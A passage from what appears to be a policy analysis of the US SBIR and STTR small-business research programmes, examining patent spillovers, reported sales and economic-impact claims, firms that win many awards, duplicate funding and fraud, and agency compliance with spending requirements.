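| Plus the rest of the United States | $2.31 million | $0.30 million |

Counting other firms' patents makes the programme look more than three times as productive if the count includes patents only loosely related to what the department asked for. The gain is smaller for patents that closely match the request. An agency that needs a specific technology should therefore expect to pay much more than one that wants new inventions of any kind.

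Costs rise again in the last row because inventors in other states produced fewer patents in the funded fields, about 0.8 fewer for each patent by an award winner on the loose match. A study of award winners alone would miss this form of crowding out. Competitors may have given up useful research, or they may have avoided duplicating work already under way.

In the published article, Myers and Lanahan conclude that for every patent an award winner produces, others produce three more. They estimate that 60% of these spillovers occur within the United States, or about 1.8 patents at home and 1.2 abroad. Many of the additional patents were in fields quite different from those the department had targeted.

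These results strengthen the case for funding research at small energy firms. An award could look like a poor investment judged by the winner's own patents and still be worthwhile once other inventors' work is included. But the estimates count patents, which vary enormously in value, and cover only one department. They also depend on the assumption that the extra state money has much the same effect as federal money.

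The results are weaker support for reserving the money for small firms, because the research that SBIR displaces at universities or larger companies also has spillovers. If a university project would also have led to three patents by others for each of its own, moving the money to a small firm gained nothing on this measure. Myers and Lanahan did not estimate what the displaced research would have produced.

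NIH is one of the few places where SBIR can be compared with a plausible alternative use of the money. Cohen, Feldman and Stern report that NIH's SBIR and STTR awards lead to about as many patents and clinical studies per dollar as its R01 grants. All three took part in the National Academies reviews they summarize. They think SBIR awards lead to more patents than the data show because firms under-report them. But R01 grants pay largely for academic research, which scientists usually publish in journals. A programme meant to produce commercial technology should have an advantage in patents, so matching R01 grants is a modest result.

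## What firms report about sales and use

Patents don't show whether anyone has bought or used an invention, so auditors and agencies have mostly asked the firms. Their surveys concentrate on Phase II projects because a Phase I feasibility study rarely leads to a product on its own.

### A few projects made half the sales

GAO's *Federal Research Small Business Innovation Research Shows Success but Can Be Strengthened* (1992) reports on a survey of firms about all 2,090 Phase II awards from 1984 to 1987. GAO dropped 202 awards because the questionnaire was undeliverable or the award turned out not to be Phase II. Firms responded for 1,457 of the remaining 1,888 projects (77%). By July 1991, 515 of those 1,457 projects (35%) had led to sales, totaling $471 million.

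| Total sales by July 1991 | Projects | Share of all 1,457 |
|---|---|---|
| None reported | 942 | 64.7% |
| Under $100,000 | 175 | 12.0% |
| $100,000 to $249,999 | 111 | 7.6% |
| $250,000 to $499,999 | 80 | 5.5% |
| $500,000 to $999,999 | 66 | 4.5% |
| $1 million to $4,999,999 | 61 | 4.2% |
| $5 million or more | 22 | 1.5% |

The 22 projects in the bottom row sold about $232 million between them, almost half the total. The six largest, at $15 million to $25 million each, accounted for about a quarter of all sales. Only one project in ten had sold at least $500,000, then the usual ceiling for a Phase II award.

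Sales were so uneven that the average is a poor guide to a typical project. The median project sold nothing, while GAO's average, which correctly includes projects without sales, was $323,000. That average falls to about $167,000 without the top 22 projects and rises to $914,000 if only the 515 projects with sales are counted.

Comparisons between agencies have the same weakness. Average sales ranged from $161,000 per project at NASA to $677,000 at Health and Human Services. But one project with $25 million in sales would add $125,000 to the average of an agency with 200 projects, so a few firms could account for much of the gap.

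The survey was also early. Experts had told GAO that a company needs five to nine years to turn a concept into a product, and about 10% of the projects had not finished Phase II. The firms selling the products forecast another $1.94 billion in sales by the end of 1993, four times what they had sold in the previous seven years.

### Later surveys and agency records

Later surveys of Defense Department projects found that a larger share had sales. SSTI, a non-profit that follows technology policy, reported preliminary results from another GAO survey in which about half the respondents had sales, averaging $756,000 per project. The National Research Council's 2014 report on the department put the share at 48%.

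The highest figures come from TechLink, a technology transfer centre at Montana State University. Its *Air Force Impact to the Economy via SBIR STTR* (2015) found that 58% of Air Force Phase II contracts had led to sales. Its *DoD SBIR National Economic Impacts, 1995-2018* (2019), which covers 16,959 contracts begun between 1995 and 2012, found the same percentage for the whole Department of Defense.

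The second study had an unusually high response rate of 96%. Staff spent 20 months on it, contacted some companies more than a dozen times, and tracked down former employees of firms that had closed. They recorded $121 billion in sales, an average of $12.2 million per contract with any sales and $7.1 million per contract overall.

NIH's figures are much lower. 27% of respondents reported sales in its 2002 survey, and 33% did in its 2008 survey. GAO's *Small Business Innovation Research* (2011) reports these results alongside those of the other large agencies.

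| Agency | Period | SBIR awards | What firms reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 2000 to March 2010 | $11 billion | $22 billion in sales and non-SBIR funding |
| Energy | 1986–2007 | $1.6 billion | $2.4 billion in sales, $1.6 billion in investment |
| NASA | Awards of 1983–1996 | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion in sales and non-SBIR funding |
| NIH | Awards of 1992–2001 | $2.2 billion | $821 million in sales |
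| NIH | Awards of 2002–2006 | $2.7 billion | $396 million in sales |
| NSF | About 2005–2010 | $628 million | $1.05 billion in revenue |

NIH officials explained that drugs and medical devices need long clinical testing and regulatory approval. The figures are also a poor basis for ranking the agencies, because the agencies surveyed different groups of firms at different times and asked different questions. For example, Defense and NASA added outside funding to sales, and a firm can raise a lot of money without selling a product.

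Even within one department, reported sales depend on when and how they are counted. The Defense Department's own records showed $2 of sales and funding per award dollar in 2010, while TechLink later found more than $8 of sales. Firms had had longer to sell by then, and TechLink also counted sales by licensees, which the department had not asked about.

*Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026), the National Academies' latest review of the department, uses contract records instead of a sales survey. The committee reports that firms received more than $4 of other Defense funding for every SBIR dollar. By 2020, SBIR and STTR participants made up nearly a third of all firms receiving the department's R&D money.

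The $4 figure covers a firm's other Defense contracts, including those unrelated to the SBIR project. It also has no comparison group of similar firms that lost. Howell and colleagues found that firms that won Air Force awards in conventional topics were no more likely to get such contracts than firms that narrowly lost. The ratio can therefore be high even where the awards made no difference.

Cohen, Feldman and Stern summarize the reviews for the civilian agencies in Issues in Science and Technology. About a third of NIH awardees later received a trademark or Food and Drug Administration clearance to market a drug or device. NSF awardees were more likely than non-awardees to publish, patent, raise private capital, be acquired or sell shares to the public. Some of that advantage presumably comes from NSF choosing the better firms.

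### Where the "$22 to $33" comes from

On 3 March 2026, as the Senate passed the bill to renew SBIR, Ed Markey said that the programme had returned "anywhere from $22 to $33 for every $1 spent". Congress's published record gives no source for the claim. The two numbers match separate studies of two parts of the programme, though his wording suggests an estimated range for the whole.

The $22 figure is the headline result of TechLink's 2019 Defense study. The $33 figure matches a study of the National Cancer Institute, which Glover cited in testimony to the Senate small business committee. According to SBTC, a trade association for small technology firms, 407 firms responded to that study and reported $9.1 billion in sales. The study put total economic output at $26.1 billion, from $787 million in awards.

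The Defense figure starts with the firms' sales, which TechLink defined broadly to include follow-on research contracts, licensing royalties, and sales by licensees and spin-out companies. Economists at the University of Colorado then entered the sales and the awards into IMPLAN, a computer model of how money moves between industries.

The IMPLAN model adds two kinds of further spending to each sale. If a firm sells $1 million of sensors, the model counts the firm's purchases from suppliers, and those suppliers' purchases from their own suppliers, as indirect output. Workers at these companies spend their wages on groceries and rent, which the model counts as induced output. At the average rates in the Defense study, the $1 million sale would add about $710,000 of indirect output and $830,000 of induced output, for a total of $2.54 million.

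A breakdown posted by the National Academies gives the Defense totals as $137 billion direct, $97 billion indirect and $113 billion induced. The direct amount almost exactly equals the $121 billion in sales plus the $16 billion in Phase I and Phase II awards, so the awards appear to be counted as part of their own return. The table removes one item at a time and divides the remainder by the awards.

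| What is counted | Amount | Per dollar of awards |
|---|---|---|
| All output | $347 billion | $21.70 |
| Without induced output | $234 billion | $14.70 |
| Without indirect output either | $137 billion | $8.60 |
| Without the awards themselves | $121 billion | $7.60 |
| Without follow-on research contracts | about $105 billion | $6.60 |

The last row uses an estimate from Incumetrics' *Strategic Options for the DOD SBIR Program* (2025) that follow-on research made up 13% of the sales. In preliminary figures from the Department of Defense, commercial sales were $76 billion, or just under $5 per award dollar, and military sales were $28 billion, or less than $2 per award dollar.

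Sales of $5 or $7 per dollar are revenue, not a return on the government's money. A firm has to pay for materials, staff and factories, and it may have spent far more of its own money than the government did. TechLink asked for the total sales of any product based on a contract, so every sale would be credited to SBIR even if the firm had received $1 million from SBIR and $50 million from investors. Total output also counts some money more than once, because the price of a finished sensor includes the price of its parts.

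Nor did the study estimate what would have happened without the awards. At the Energy Department, Howell found that more than half of the near-losers had made sales too. In simplified form, a return to the firm would be:

return = (profit with the award − profit without it) ÷ cost of the award

Suppose a $1 million award leads to a product with sales of $10 million and costs of $9 million. Without the award, the firm would have sold a simpler version for $6 million at a cost of $5.4 million. The award therefore added $400,000 of profit, or 40 cents per award dollar. TechLink would report $10 of sales and more than $25 of total output per award dollar. The full return to society could be much higher than 40 cents if customers valued the product above its price or other companies learned from it, but neither of TechLink's ratios measures those benefits.

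Almost any other use of the money would also produce indirect and induced output in IMPLAN. A university or a large contractor would have paid staff and suppliers too if the department had spent the money there. The study's 1.5 million jobs are job-years, so one job that lasts ten years counts ten times. The average was about 65,600 jobs at a time.

The result also depends on which years the study covers. TechLink moved the Defense study's starting point back to 1995 partly because its staff had noticed that some pre-2000 awards seemed to have had large economic effects. Its earlier Air Force study, which covered contracts completed from 2000 to 2013, found $14.7 billion in sales on $4 billion of awards, or $3.70 per dollar. The Defense study found more than twice as much per dollar. The share of contracts with sales was 58% in both studies, so the extra sales must have come from larger successes.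 The Defense study's inclusion of other military branches and its longer follow-up may explain some of the difference.

TechLink believes it understated the impact, partly because it did not adjust old sales for inflation. But firms received the awards before they made the sales, so if the award total is also unadjusted, as it appears to be, adjusting both would lower the ratio of sales to awards. TechLink also has an interest in the findings, since the Defense Department funds it and commissioned the study, and TechLink helps small firms obtain SBIR contracts.

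### Missing answers and unchecked claims

Firms seeking another award have a reason to exaggerate. In 2011 the Defense Department scored applicants with four or more completed Phase II awards on past commercialization. Those in the lowest fifth could receive no more than half the points available for commercial potential. The department checked the reports and, after its 2010 review, sent about 300 queries to applicants whose figures looked wrong, but Army officials told GAO they would rather use federal contract records. The other four agencies GAO examined generally did not verify what firms told them.

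Non-response can bias these figures as much as false answers can. In GAO's 1991 survey, firms did not respond for 431 projects. The true share of projects with sales was 27% if none of those 431 had sales and 50% if all of them did. TechLink lacked information on only 443 of its 16,959 contracts, so non-response could hardly have changed its 58% figure.

Researchers who wait long enough for sales to appear may find that the firms are gone. In NIH's 2002 survey, 2% of the sample was unusable one year after the award ended, mostly because firms had closed or could not be found. After ten years, the share was 52%. Some of the missing firms had presumably failed, but larger companies may have bought others because their technology worked, so it is unclear whether leaving them out makes average sales look too high or too low. *Solving the Surveyor's Dilemma* (2020), from the think tank ITIF, used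 TechLink's data to estimate the sales that surveys miss when they are done too soon.

Adding government purchases to private sales also hides which of the programme's goals a project served. In the GAO survey that SSTI describes, 52% of sales from Defense Department projects went to the department or its main contractors. Such a sale is good evidence that the military wanted the product, but it is also further public spending.

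Congress tried to fix the data in 2000 by telling the SBA to build a database of commercialization results by June 2001. The SBA had not finished it ten years after that deadline, and the Phase III records were still unreliable in 2025. The 2026 law adds fields to the SBIR database and calls for better federal procurement data.

### Whether sales are the right test

Commercialization is one of four goals in the statute, and GAO noted in 1992 that neither Congress nor the SBA had set criteria for judging any of them. GAO compared agencies by sales from the projects they funded. The Defense Department objected that its mission was too different for the comparison to be fair. GAO accepted that the mission affected the results, but suggested that Congress consider having the department favour "dual-use" technologies, which have both military and civilian customers. Nine Defense projects in GAO's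 survey had already sold at least $500,000 to each type of customer.

In a 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, George Brown, a former chairman of the House science committee, and James Turner argued that SBIR should be judged by whether its ideas end up in commercial products or government purchases. They defined innovation this way and thought SBIR money was too scarce to spend on topics that interested neither kind of customer. They wanted the test to vary by agency. NSF's only goal should probably be commercial products, while Defense should devote part of its programme to things the government would buy. Each agency would set separate targets for commercial products and government purchases, and report the results for each.

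Others think that any emphasis on commercialization comes at the expense of the other goals. Gallo reports that some experts ask Congress to leave agencies flexible, while others want SBIR to focus more sharply on commercialization. Cohen, Feldman and Stern warn that focusing narrowly on private sales could mean overlooking defence technology that moves into follow-on research or a larger contractor's product.

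The objection is strongest when the government is the only possible buyer. The price of a military component does not show how many lives it saves or whether it deters an attack. Sales are also hard to trace when they are made through a larger contractor or after one buys the firm. The National Academies' 2026 review cites an estimate that taking even a component from an early laboratory demonstration to a working prototype probably costs about $20 million and takes five years. A Phase II award is normally limited to about $2 million, so a lack of sales soon afterwards is weak evidence of poor research.

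A better test for these projects would be whether the agency went on to use the technology. For about 15 years, NASA has recorded each project's "technology readiness level", a scale from 1 for an idea to 9 for successful use. About 70% of its projects started at level 3 or 4 and finished between 4 and 6. The Defense Department keeps no uniform record of these levels and has no systematic way to track Phase III funding, so it cannot say how many of its SBIR projects ended up in military use, the result it says matters most.

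Different agencies can reasonably use different tests, provided they choose them before the results come in. Otherwise an agency whose firms have poor sales can point to patents or jobs instead. Brown and Turner noted that the Commerce Department's Advanced Technology Program, which also funded company research, had set its performance measures before making its first award and then studied every completed project against them.

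## Firms that win many awards, and duplicate funding

A small firm can earn a steady income by repeatedly winning SBIR awards, without selling a product. Critics call such firms "SBIR mills" and argue that they seldom commercialize their research and take awards that newcomers could have used. Defenders reply that these firms win in open competition and do specialized work that agencies need.

### How a firm can live on awards

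If a company wins 10 Phase I awards of $150,000 every year, and half of them lead to a Phase II award of $1 million, it receives $6.5 million a year. If each employee costs $200,000, including overheads, the company can support about 32 people indefinitely. At the 2019 success rate of 19%, it would have to submit about 53 Phase I proposals a year to win 10, so writing proposals would be one of its main activities.

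Officials at Homeland Security, Defense and NASA told GAO that frequent winners may understand federal research needs better because of their past awards. Transportation officials said these firms also know the programme's requirements better.

Frequent winners can also spread fixed costs over more awards. Awards from national security agencies often require expensive auditing and cybersecurity arrangements. If these cost $300,000 a year, a firm with one award must recover it all from that project, while a firm with 30 awards needs only $10,000 from each. The same applies to laboratories and to staff who prepare proposals.

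Some of these advantages make the research cheaper or better. For example, a firm that already owns the right test equipment can do more with the same award. But skill at writing proposals can win awards without improving the research, and an agency may find it hard to tell these two kinds of advantage apart.

### The 22 firms in GAO's study

In 2022 Congress told GAO to examine firms that had won at least 50 Phase II awards in fiscal 2011–2020. In *Small Business Research Programs* (2024), GAO found 22 such firms among the 6,865 that had won any Phase II award. These 22 firms, 0.3% of the winners, received 11% of Phase II awards (2,266 of 19,732) and 10% of Phase II dollars. Including Phase I, they received $3.2 billion of the $32.6 billion that agencies awarded, in 2022 dollars.

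Over the decade, the largest winner received 503 Phase I and 235 Phase II awards worth $331 million, or about $33 million a year. The smallest of the 22 received $64 million.

The leading firms' share of awards seems to have changed little as the programme grew. GAO's 1999 review found that the 25 most frequent winners received about 11% of awards, worth more than $900 million, between fiscal 1983 and 1997. The comparison is rough because the two periods differ in length.

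The multiple awardees had a median of 161 employees, compared with 47 at firms with 16 to 49 Phase II awards and six at firms with 15 or fewer. All were presumably still within the legal limit of 500.

The size of the 22 companies also suggests that many of them had other income. The median multiple awardee received about $118 million over the decade, or roughly $73,000 a year for each of 161 employees, which would probably not cover an engineer's salary and overheads. This calculation is rough because the firms reported their own staff numbers and some probably depended on SBIR far more than others.

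GAO also calculated the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a standard measure of market concentration. The index is the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share, so it approaches zero when many firms have similar shares and reaches 10,000 when one firm has everything. Regulators consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800. The index for SBIR and STTR was 11 for Phase II awards and 10 for dollars.

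So no firm dominates the programme as a whole. But the index treats all awards as one market, even though missile sensor makers don't compete with vaccine developers. It can't show whether the same two or three companies regularly win the awards in a narrow field.

### Why agencies differ

The table combines GAO's figures on multiple awardees with its figures on topics and limits. The limits are those in force in March 2024.

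| Agency | Phase II awards to multiple awardees, 2011–2020 | Awards from conventional topics, 2019–2021 | Limit on each firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homeland Security | 26% | 100% | None |
| Transportation | 23% | 100% | None |
| Defense | 17% | 69% | None |
| Energy | 12% | 92% | 10 proposals per Phase I solicitation |
| Commerce | 10% | 58% | None |
| NASA | 10% | 100% | 10 proposals per solicitation, with limits on Phase I awards |
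| Environmental Protection Agency | 6% | 100% | 1 proposal per solicitation |
| Agriculture | 3% | 0% | 2 Phase I awards a year |
| Health and Human Services | 2% | 29% | None |
| Education | 1% | 5% | None |
| NSF | 0% | 0% | 1 Phase I proposal per solicitation |

Homeland Security made the highest percentage of its Phase II awards to multiple awardees, but that was only 46 awards. Defense made 1,718, three-quarters of the total. At the other ten agencies together, multiple awardees won just under 6% of Phase II awards, so the dispute about SBIR mills is mostly about Defense.

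Agencies that write specific topics tend to make more awards to multiple awardees, and the same pattern appears within Defense. The Army and Navy used conventional topics almost exclusively and gave these firms 20% and 19% of their Phase II awards. The Air Force, which made only 34% of its awards under conventional topics, gave them 12%.

Limits on proposals may also matter, since the three agencies that gave the highest shares of their awards to multiple awardees have none. NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency used only conventional topics but had lower shares than Defense, perhaps because they limit proposals. But Health and Human Services has no limit either, and it gave multiple awardees only 2% of its awards.

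These are correlations across 11 agencies that differ in many other ways. Defense and Homeland Security buy technology for their own use, which gives them a reason to specify what they want and to return to suppliers they know. GAO also found that Health and Human Services and NSF made more effort to recruit new applicants, for example through partnerships with universities that serve minority students. In 2019 the three agencies with the highest shares reported little recruiting beyond attending conferences and similar events.

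The topic figures also cover only 2019–2021, while the award figures go back to 2011. The Air Force started using open topics in 2018, so they cannot explain its awards from 2011 to 2017. Switching to open topics or adding a limit might reduce concentration, but GAO's figures do not show by how much.

### What the frequent winners produced

GAO compared the 22 firms' sales and investment with those of the 126 firms that had won 16 to 49 Phase II awards, though four of the 126 had no usable data. Firms with fewer awards do not have to document their sales, so the comparison is between very frequent and fairly frequent winners and leaves out newcomers.

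GAO's figures show how much firms reported for each dollar of Phase II money.

| Source of sales or investment | 16–49 Phase II awards | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Private | $0.32 | $0.19 |
| Defense Department | $0.40 | $0.45 |
| Federal Phase III awards | $0.26 | $0.17 |
| Other federal | $0.17 | $0.08 |
| Total | $1.15 | $0.89 |

Firms that make military equipment would be expected to have low private sales. GAO read the 22 firms' websites and judged that 10 firms developed technology mainly for military use. The other 12 made products that might also have civilian customers, such as helicopter sensors that help pilots navigate storms.

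Military specialization does not explain the whole gap. If these firms sold less privately because they were serving the government, the government should have bought more from them. Defense did spend slightly more per award dollar, but the three government rows add up to 70 cents for multiple awardees and 83 cents for the others. Government customers therefore account for about half of the total difference of 26 cents.

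The difference may still be a poor guide to a typical firm, because SBIR sales are so uneven that one or two successes in the larger group could have raised its average considerably. The figures also include awards made as late as 2020, many of which had little time to produce sales.

Multiple awardees' Phase II awards were also slightly less likely to be linked to patents. GAO linked 3.4% of them to at least one patent, compared with 5.1% for firms with 16 to 49 awards and 4.2% for firms with 15 or fewer. At the 4.2% rate, the 22 firms would have had about 95 awards linked to patents over ten years instead of about 77.

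Six of the 10 firms GAO interviewed said they might protect their work in ways other than patenting. SBIR gives a firm 20 years of exclusive rights to the data it produces, and during that time the government generally may not disclose the data outside government without the firm's permission. Patenting an idea makes it public and ends that protection for whatever the patent discloses.

The ownership of the 22 firms did little for the programme's goal of wider participation. Women owned one of the firms, and people from disadvantaged groups owned none. Among firms with 15 or fewer Phase II awards, women owned 13% and people from disadvantaged groups owned 8%. At those rates, a group of 22 would include about three women-owned firms and two disadvantaged-owned firms, so the shortfall is only about two firms in each category. Larger firms may also employ more women and people from disadvantaged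 groups as project leaders, but most agencies had no demographic data on project leaders.

### An earlier and more favourable result

In 1989, GAO reported on 285 projects that had completed Phase II. Firms with 11 or more Phase I awards had carried out a quarter of them. About 25% of these firms' projects had led to products or services on sale, the same proportion as for other firms.

The SBA had reached a similar view in 1987, when it looked at firms with at least seven Phase I awards and described them as "just as committed, or more so" to performing and commercializing their projects. The SBA oversaw the programme, so its view was hardly independent.

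The 1989 and 2024 results can both be right because they measure different things. In 1989, GAO counted projects with any sales, so a project with $5,000 in sales counted the same as one with $5 million. In 2024, it measured sales and investment per award dollar, so large successes mattered much more.

The firms also differed. A company with 11 Phase I awards in the 1980s may have had only a few Phase II awards, while each firm in GAO's later group had at least 50. The frequent winners in the 1989 comparison had completed only about 71 projects, so a real difference of ten percentage points between the two groups could have gone unnoticed.

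Howell found that earlier winners gained less from another award, and Lerner found that multiple awards did not improve a firm's growth further. These findings are more relevant than a repeat winner's sales to whether another award is worthwhile, because a firm can have respectable sales and still get little from its next award.

### The case for repeat winners

Officials at the six agencies with the highest shares told GAO that multiple awardees had helped meet their research needs. NASA officials said few businesses have expertise in heliophysics, the study of the sun and its effects on space. Energy officials said start-ups may lack the necessary laboratories and equipment. These are plausible reasons to return to the same firms, but the officials cited no measurements to support them.

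Another defence is that the firms keep winning on merit. Senator Markey argued that a cap on awards would "place a limit on the best ideas", according to the Congressional Research Service. Competition makes it less likely that agencies hand money to favourites. But a reviewer's judgement that a proposal is good does not show whether the firm needs the award to do the work.

Weak sales can also be due to the customer. Defense officials told GAO that the department often declines to buy the results of successful projects because its needs, priorities or budgets have changed since the award, so the technology arrives too early or too late. A firm that specializes in military research can therefore do good work repeatedly and still have few sales.

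Repeat winners may also benefit other companies. Eight of the 10 firms GAO interviewed said that SBIR companies may train people who later start their own businesses. GAO also cites *Evaluating the Tail of the Distribution* (Feldman and colleagues, 2022) for this point. This benefit would not appear in the original firm's sales.

The National Academies warn against treating all repeat winners alike, in a passage that the Congressional Research Service quotes. Of two firms with equally many awards, one may have won them because its technology is unusually hard to commercialize, and the other because winning awards is its business model. A firm that works with one agency for years may become a valuable specialist supplier, while one that applies to many agencies may be looking for new uses for its technology, or merely exploiting its familiarity with the application process.

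### Why the 2022 standards barely bind

Congress has set minimum performance standards for firms that win many awards. Firms with at least 21 Phase I awards in five years must have won at least one Phase II award for every four Phase I awards. Firms with at least 16 Phase II awards in ten years must also show some sales, investment or patents. A firm that fails either standard cannot submit new Phase I proposals for a year.

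The *SBIR and STTR Extension Act of 2022* added stricter standards for the most frequent winners, effective from April 2023.

| Firm's record | Stricter standard |
|---|---|
| 51 or more Phase I awards in five years | One Phase II award for every two Phase I awards |
| 51 to 100 Phase II awards in ten years | Sales and investment averaging $250,000 per Phase II award |
| 101 or more Phase II awards in ten years | Sales and investment averaging $450,000 per Phase II award |

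Neither standard is very demanding. Across the programme, agencies make about one Phase II award for every two Phase I awards, and the 22 multiple awardees had a slightly higher ratio. Their average Phase II award was about $1.1 million, so the sales standard requires roughly 22 or 40 cents per award dollar. As a group, they reported 89 cents. Outside investment also counts toward the sales standard, so a firm could pass without selling anything.

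Six firms failed the stricter standards in fiscal 2023. Four fell short on progress to Phase II and four on sales and investment, including two that fell short on both. A firm that misses only the stricter standards may still win up to 20 awards a year from each agency, counting Phase I and direct-to-Phase II awards. The Congressional Research Service has described the six as ineligible for future awards, but that is the penalty for missing the minimum standards.

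This limit is generous. Only eight of the 22 multiple awardees averaged more than 20 Phase I awards a year from all agencies combined. Of the six firms that failed, GAO found that three might no longer be eligible for SBIR for other reasons, and a fourth did not plan to seek more than 20 awards from any one agency. The limit might therefore affect only the remaining two firms, both working for Defense.

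GAO also estimated what would have happened if the standard for progress to Phase II had applied in fiscal 2017–2021. Nine firms would have failed it in at least one year, and five of them would together have lost an estimated 165 Defense awards worth $27.5 million, about 0.6% of all Phase I money in those years. Agencies can ask the SBA to waive the penalty for work that is critical to their mission or national security.

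The estimate assumes that firms would not have changed their behaviour, but they probably would have. Representatives of five of the 10 firms GAO interviewed said they could choose lower-risk ideas that were more likely to reach Phase II. Two others said they could apply to agencies that make more Phase II awards. A stricter standard might therefore improve firms' scores while making their research more cautious.

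### The rejected lifetime cap

Senator Ernst's bill, the INNOVATE Act, included a $75 million lifetime cap that, unlike the 2022 standards, would have affected nearly all of the 22 multiple awardees. In fiscal 2011–2020 alone, 21 of them received more than $75 million in 2022 dollars.

A cap of $75 million per firm, counting only awards from 2011 on, would have moved about $1.6 billion to other firms over the decade, or 5% of all SBIR and STTR awards. A lifetime cap would have moved more, because it would also have counted earlier awards.

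Whether this would have improved the research depends on who received the money instead. Howell's results suggest that young, first-time winners would have gained more from it, at least in energy. But if only three firms know how to make a component the Navy needs, excluding one could leave the Navy with a worse proposal. A cap on total awards also treats a firm that has repeatedly supplied useful technology the same as one that has produced only reports.

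The bill would also have barred firms with annual receipts above $40 million from applying for Phase I, and limited each firm to 25 proposals a year to any one agency. The Senate version would have required firms with more than 25 Phase II awards to have received more in total from other sources than from SBIR and STTR, and to have drawn 65% of their income over three recent years from those sources.

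This last test addresses dependence on awards more directly than a dollar cap, because it allows a successful firm to keep winning. However, a firm could meet it with income from unrelated consulting. A rival bill would only have required the SBA to assess the sales, investment and other federal awards of the most frequent winners each year.

The final compromise left out the lifetime cap. Zhang reports that Markey welcomed its removal as a benefit to small businesses and research institutions.

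### Limits on proposals from fiscal 2027

The 2026 law has required agencies to limit proposals since 1 October 2026, the start of fiscal 2027. *SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Brings New Opportunities and Obligations to Consider* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that the law requires limits because a few firms submit very large numbers of proposals, which takes up reviewers' time and may crowd out newcomers.

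Agencies may limit the number of proposals per firm for each fiscal year, each solicitation or each topic, and the choice affects how much the limit restricts firms that apply to many topics. Suppose a firm sends one proposal to each of 200 Defense topics. At the 24% success rate that GAO found for conventional Defense topics in 2023, it would win about 48 awards. A limit of one proposal per topic would not affect the firm, but a limit of 25 proposals a year would reduce its expected awards to six.

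Some agencies had limits before the law required them. NSF allowed each firm one Phase I proposal per solicitation and issued an average of about four relevant solicitations a year in the decade GAO studied. NASA allowed 10 proposals per solicitation, with no more than five SBIR and two STTR Phase I awards. The Defense Department, which makes most of the awards to multiple awardees, had no limit in March 2024.

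Erin Neal, who represents awardees, told Zhang that senior Defense leaders have indicated that they intend to set limits by topic. If so, the new rule may do little to reduce repeat winning where it is most common. Neal said an annual limit on each company "would be the death of some of these companies", because they usually submit seven or eight proposals to win one or two. This suggests that a strict limit could harm some small firms that depend on frequent applications, as well as the largest winners.

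Agencies can also waive their limits for urgent topics, but for no more than 5% of topics in a year. They must tell congressional committees how they chose the limits and report any waivers.

### When two agencies pay for the same work

A firm may lawfully win many awards for different projects. It may also send similar proposals to several agencies, as long as it tells them it has done so. It breaks the rules if it conceals the overlap and is paid twice for the same work. The second payment then adds no research, unlike another award for a new project.

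GAO's 1995 report described duplicate funding as a growing problem. Agency officials said that a few companies had received money for the same proposal two, three or even five times before anyone noticed. The companies had also submitted equivalent reports to each agency at the end of Phase I.

The Justice Department sued one company for $4.2 million, three times the roughly $1.4 million it had allegedly obtained in duplicate funding from NSF, NASA and parts of the Defense Department. The complaint alleged that the company had recycled 11 research ideas in 40 duplicate submissions.

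Agencies could easily miss such cases. The SBA's award database ran about nine months behind, so an official checking for recent awards at another agency had to ask someone there. NSF's inspector general also found that the agency's form did not make clear whether applicants were certifying their statements about other proposals, which could make prosecution harder. NSF changed the form.

Other cases were less clear. One company won Phase I awards from NASA and the Army for instruments to measure water droplets in clouds, and both agencies selected it for Phase II. NASA withdrew in April 1994 after learning of the Army project, arguing that the two instruments used the same innovation. The company replied that one instrument was for aircraft and the other for the ground, and that each needed its own new technology. The Army's technical manager agreed that the company should have disclosed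 the NASA work, but the Army thought the project valuable and funded it in June. NSF later discovered that it had also given the company a Phase II award for an airborne droplet instrument, and referred the matter to its inspector general.

The difficulty arose partly because the rules did not define "similar" research. NSF's inspector general proposed a useful definition, under which two projects overlap if any step done for one would not need repeating for the other. An agency can then pay for the shared step once and fund the remaining work separately. NSF adopted the definition and reduced some of its 1994 awards to remove overlaps.

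Officials thought blatant fraud was rare and honest confusion somewhat more common. NASA's programme manager estimated that duplication might affect 1% to 2% of proposals. GAO warned that the problem could grow as the larger set-aside attracted more proposals. It recommended clearer definitions, a review of the certification form and shared access to current award records.

### Fraud cases since then

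Fraud has continued, and duplicate funding is only one form of it. Slides from SRAI (2024), a society of research administrators, describe applicants who sought more than $24 million in SBIR and STTR funding between 1997 and 2011. They forged letters of support, exaggerated the size of their staff and misrepresented their access to laboratories and equipment.

In September 2024 GAO published an analysis of 37 fraud schemes against the two programmes. Of these, 25 involved awards from more than one agency, and 14 involved both SBIR and STTR. GAO identified about $34.7 million in civil settlements, less than 1% of what agencies spent on SBIR in 2022 alone. Settlements are a poor measure of total losses because they cover only schemes that were discovered and settled.

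GAO reports that inspectors general or military investigators at all 11 agencies have listed warning signs of SBIR fraud. They open investigations in response to referrals, and most also act on suspicious activity or information from other investigators. GAO's *Small Business Research and Development Programs* found that thousands of firms with awards in fiscal 2016–2021 showed at least one risk indicator. An indicator is a reason to look more closely, and some may come from errors in the records, since GAO also called for better award data.

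The SBA publishes a list of convictions and civil cases to deter fraud and help agencies check applicants. An archived version includes a Kansas engineering firm that agreed in 2020 to pay $672,352 to settle allegations of false claims. But GAO found that some agencies did not know they had to report cases for the list. An agency that checks the list can therefore miss a firm that another agency has already caught. GAO also found that most agencies had not assessed their fraud risks in line with its recommended practices.

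## Whether agencies spend the required share

GAO audits SBIR spending by comparing what each agency spent on small firms with the required percentage of its outside research budget. The audits can show that the money reached small firms, but not whether the research was worth paying for. In 1993, the National Cancer Institute used up its reserved money by funding almost every proposal that reviewers had not rejected. If it had held some of the money for better proposals, auditors could have counted the unspent money as a shortfall.

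### How many agencies met the minimum

GAO published its first review in October 1985. Of the 12 agencies with large enough research budgets, 11 had set up programmes in fiscal 1983 and 1984, and all 12 had them in 1985. GAO concluded that the agencies were mostly meeting the funding requirements, but that most were not fully reporting on their goals for small-business participation.

The law that renewed SBIR in 2011 required GAO to audit compliance regularly. The table gives the results for single years. *Analysis shows only four in 10 civilian agencies compliant with minimum SBIR* (Ballard, 2021) reported the 2018 figure, which SSTI took from the SBA's annual report.

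| Fiscal year | Minimum SBIR share | Agencies that met it | Agencies that met the STTR minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 2.5% | 10 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| 2012 | 2.6% | 8 of 11 | 2 of 5 |
| 2013 | 2.7% | 9 of 11 | 4 of 5 |
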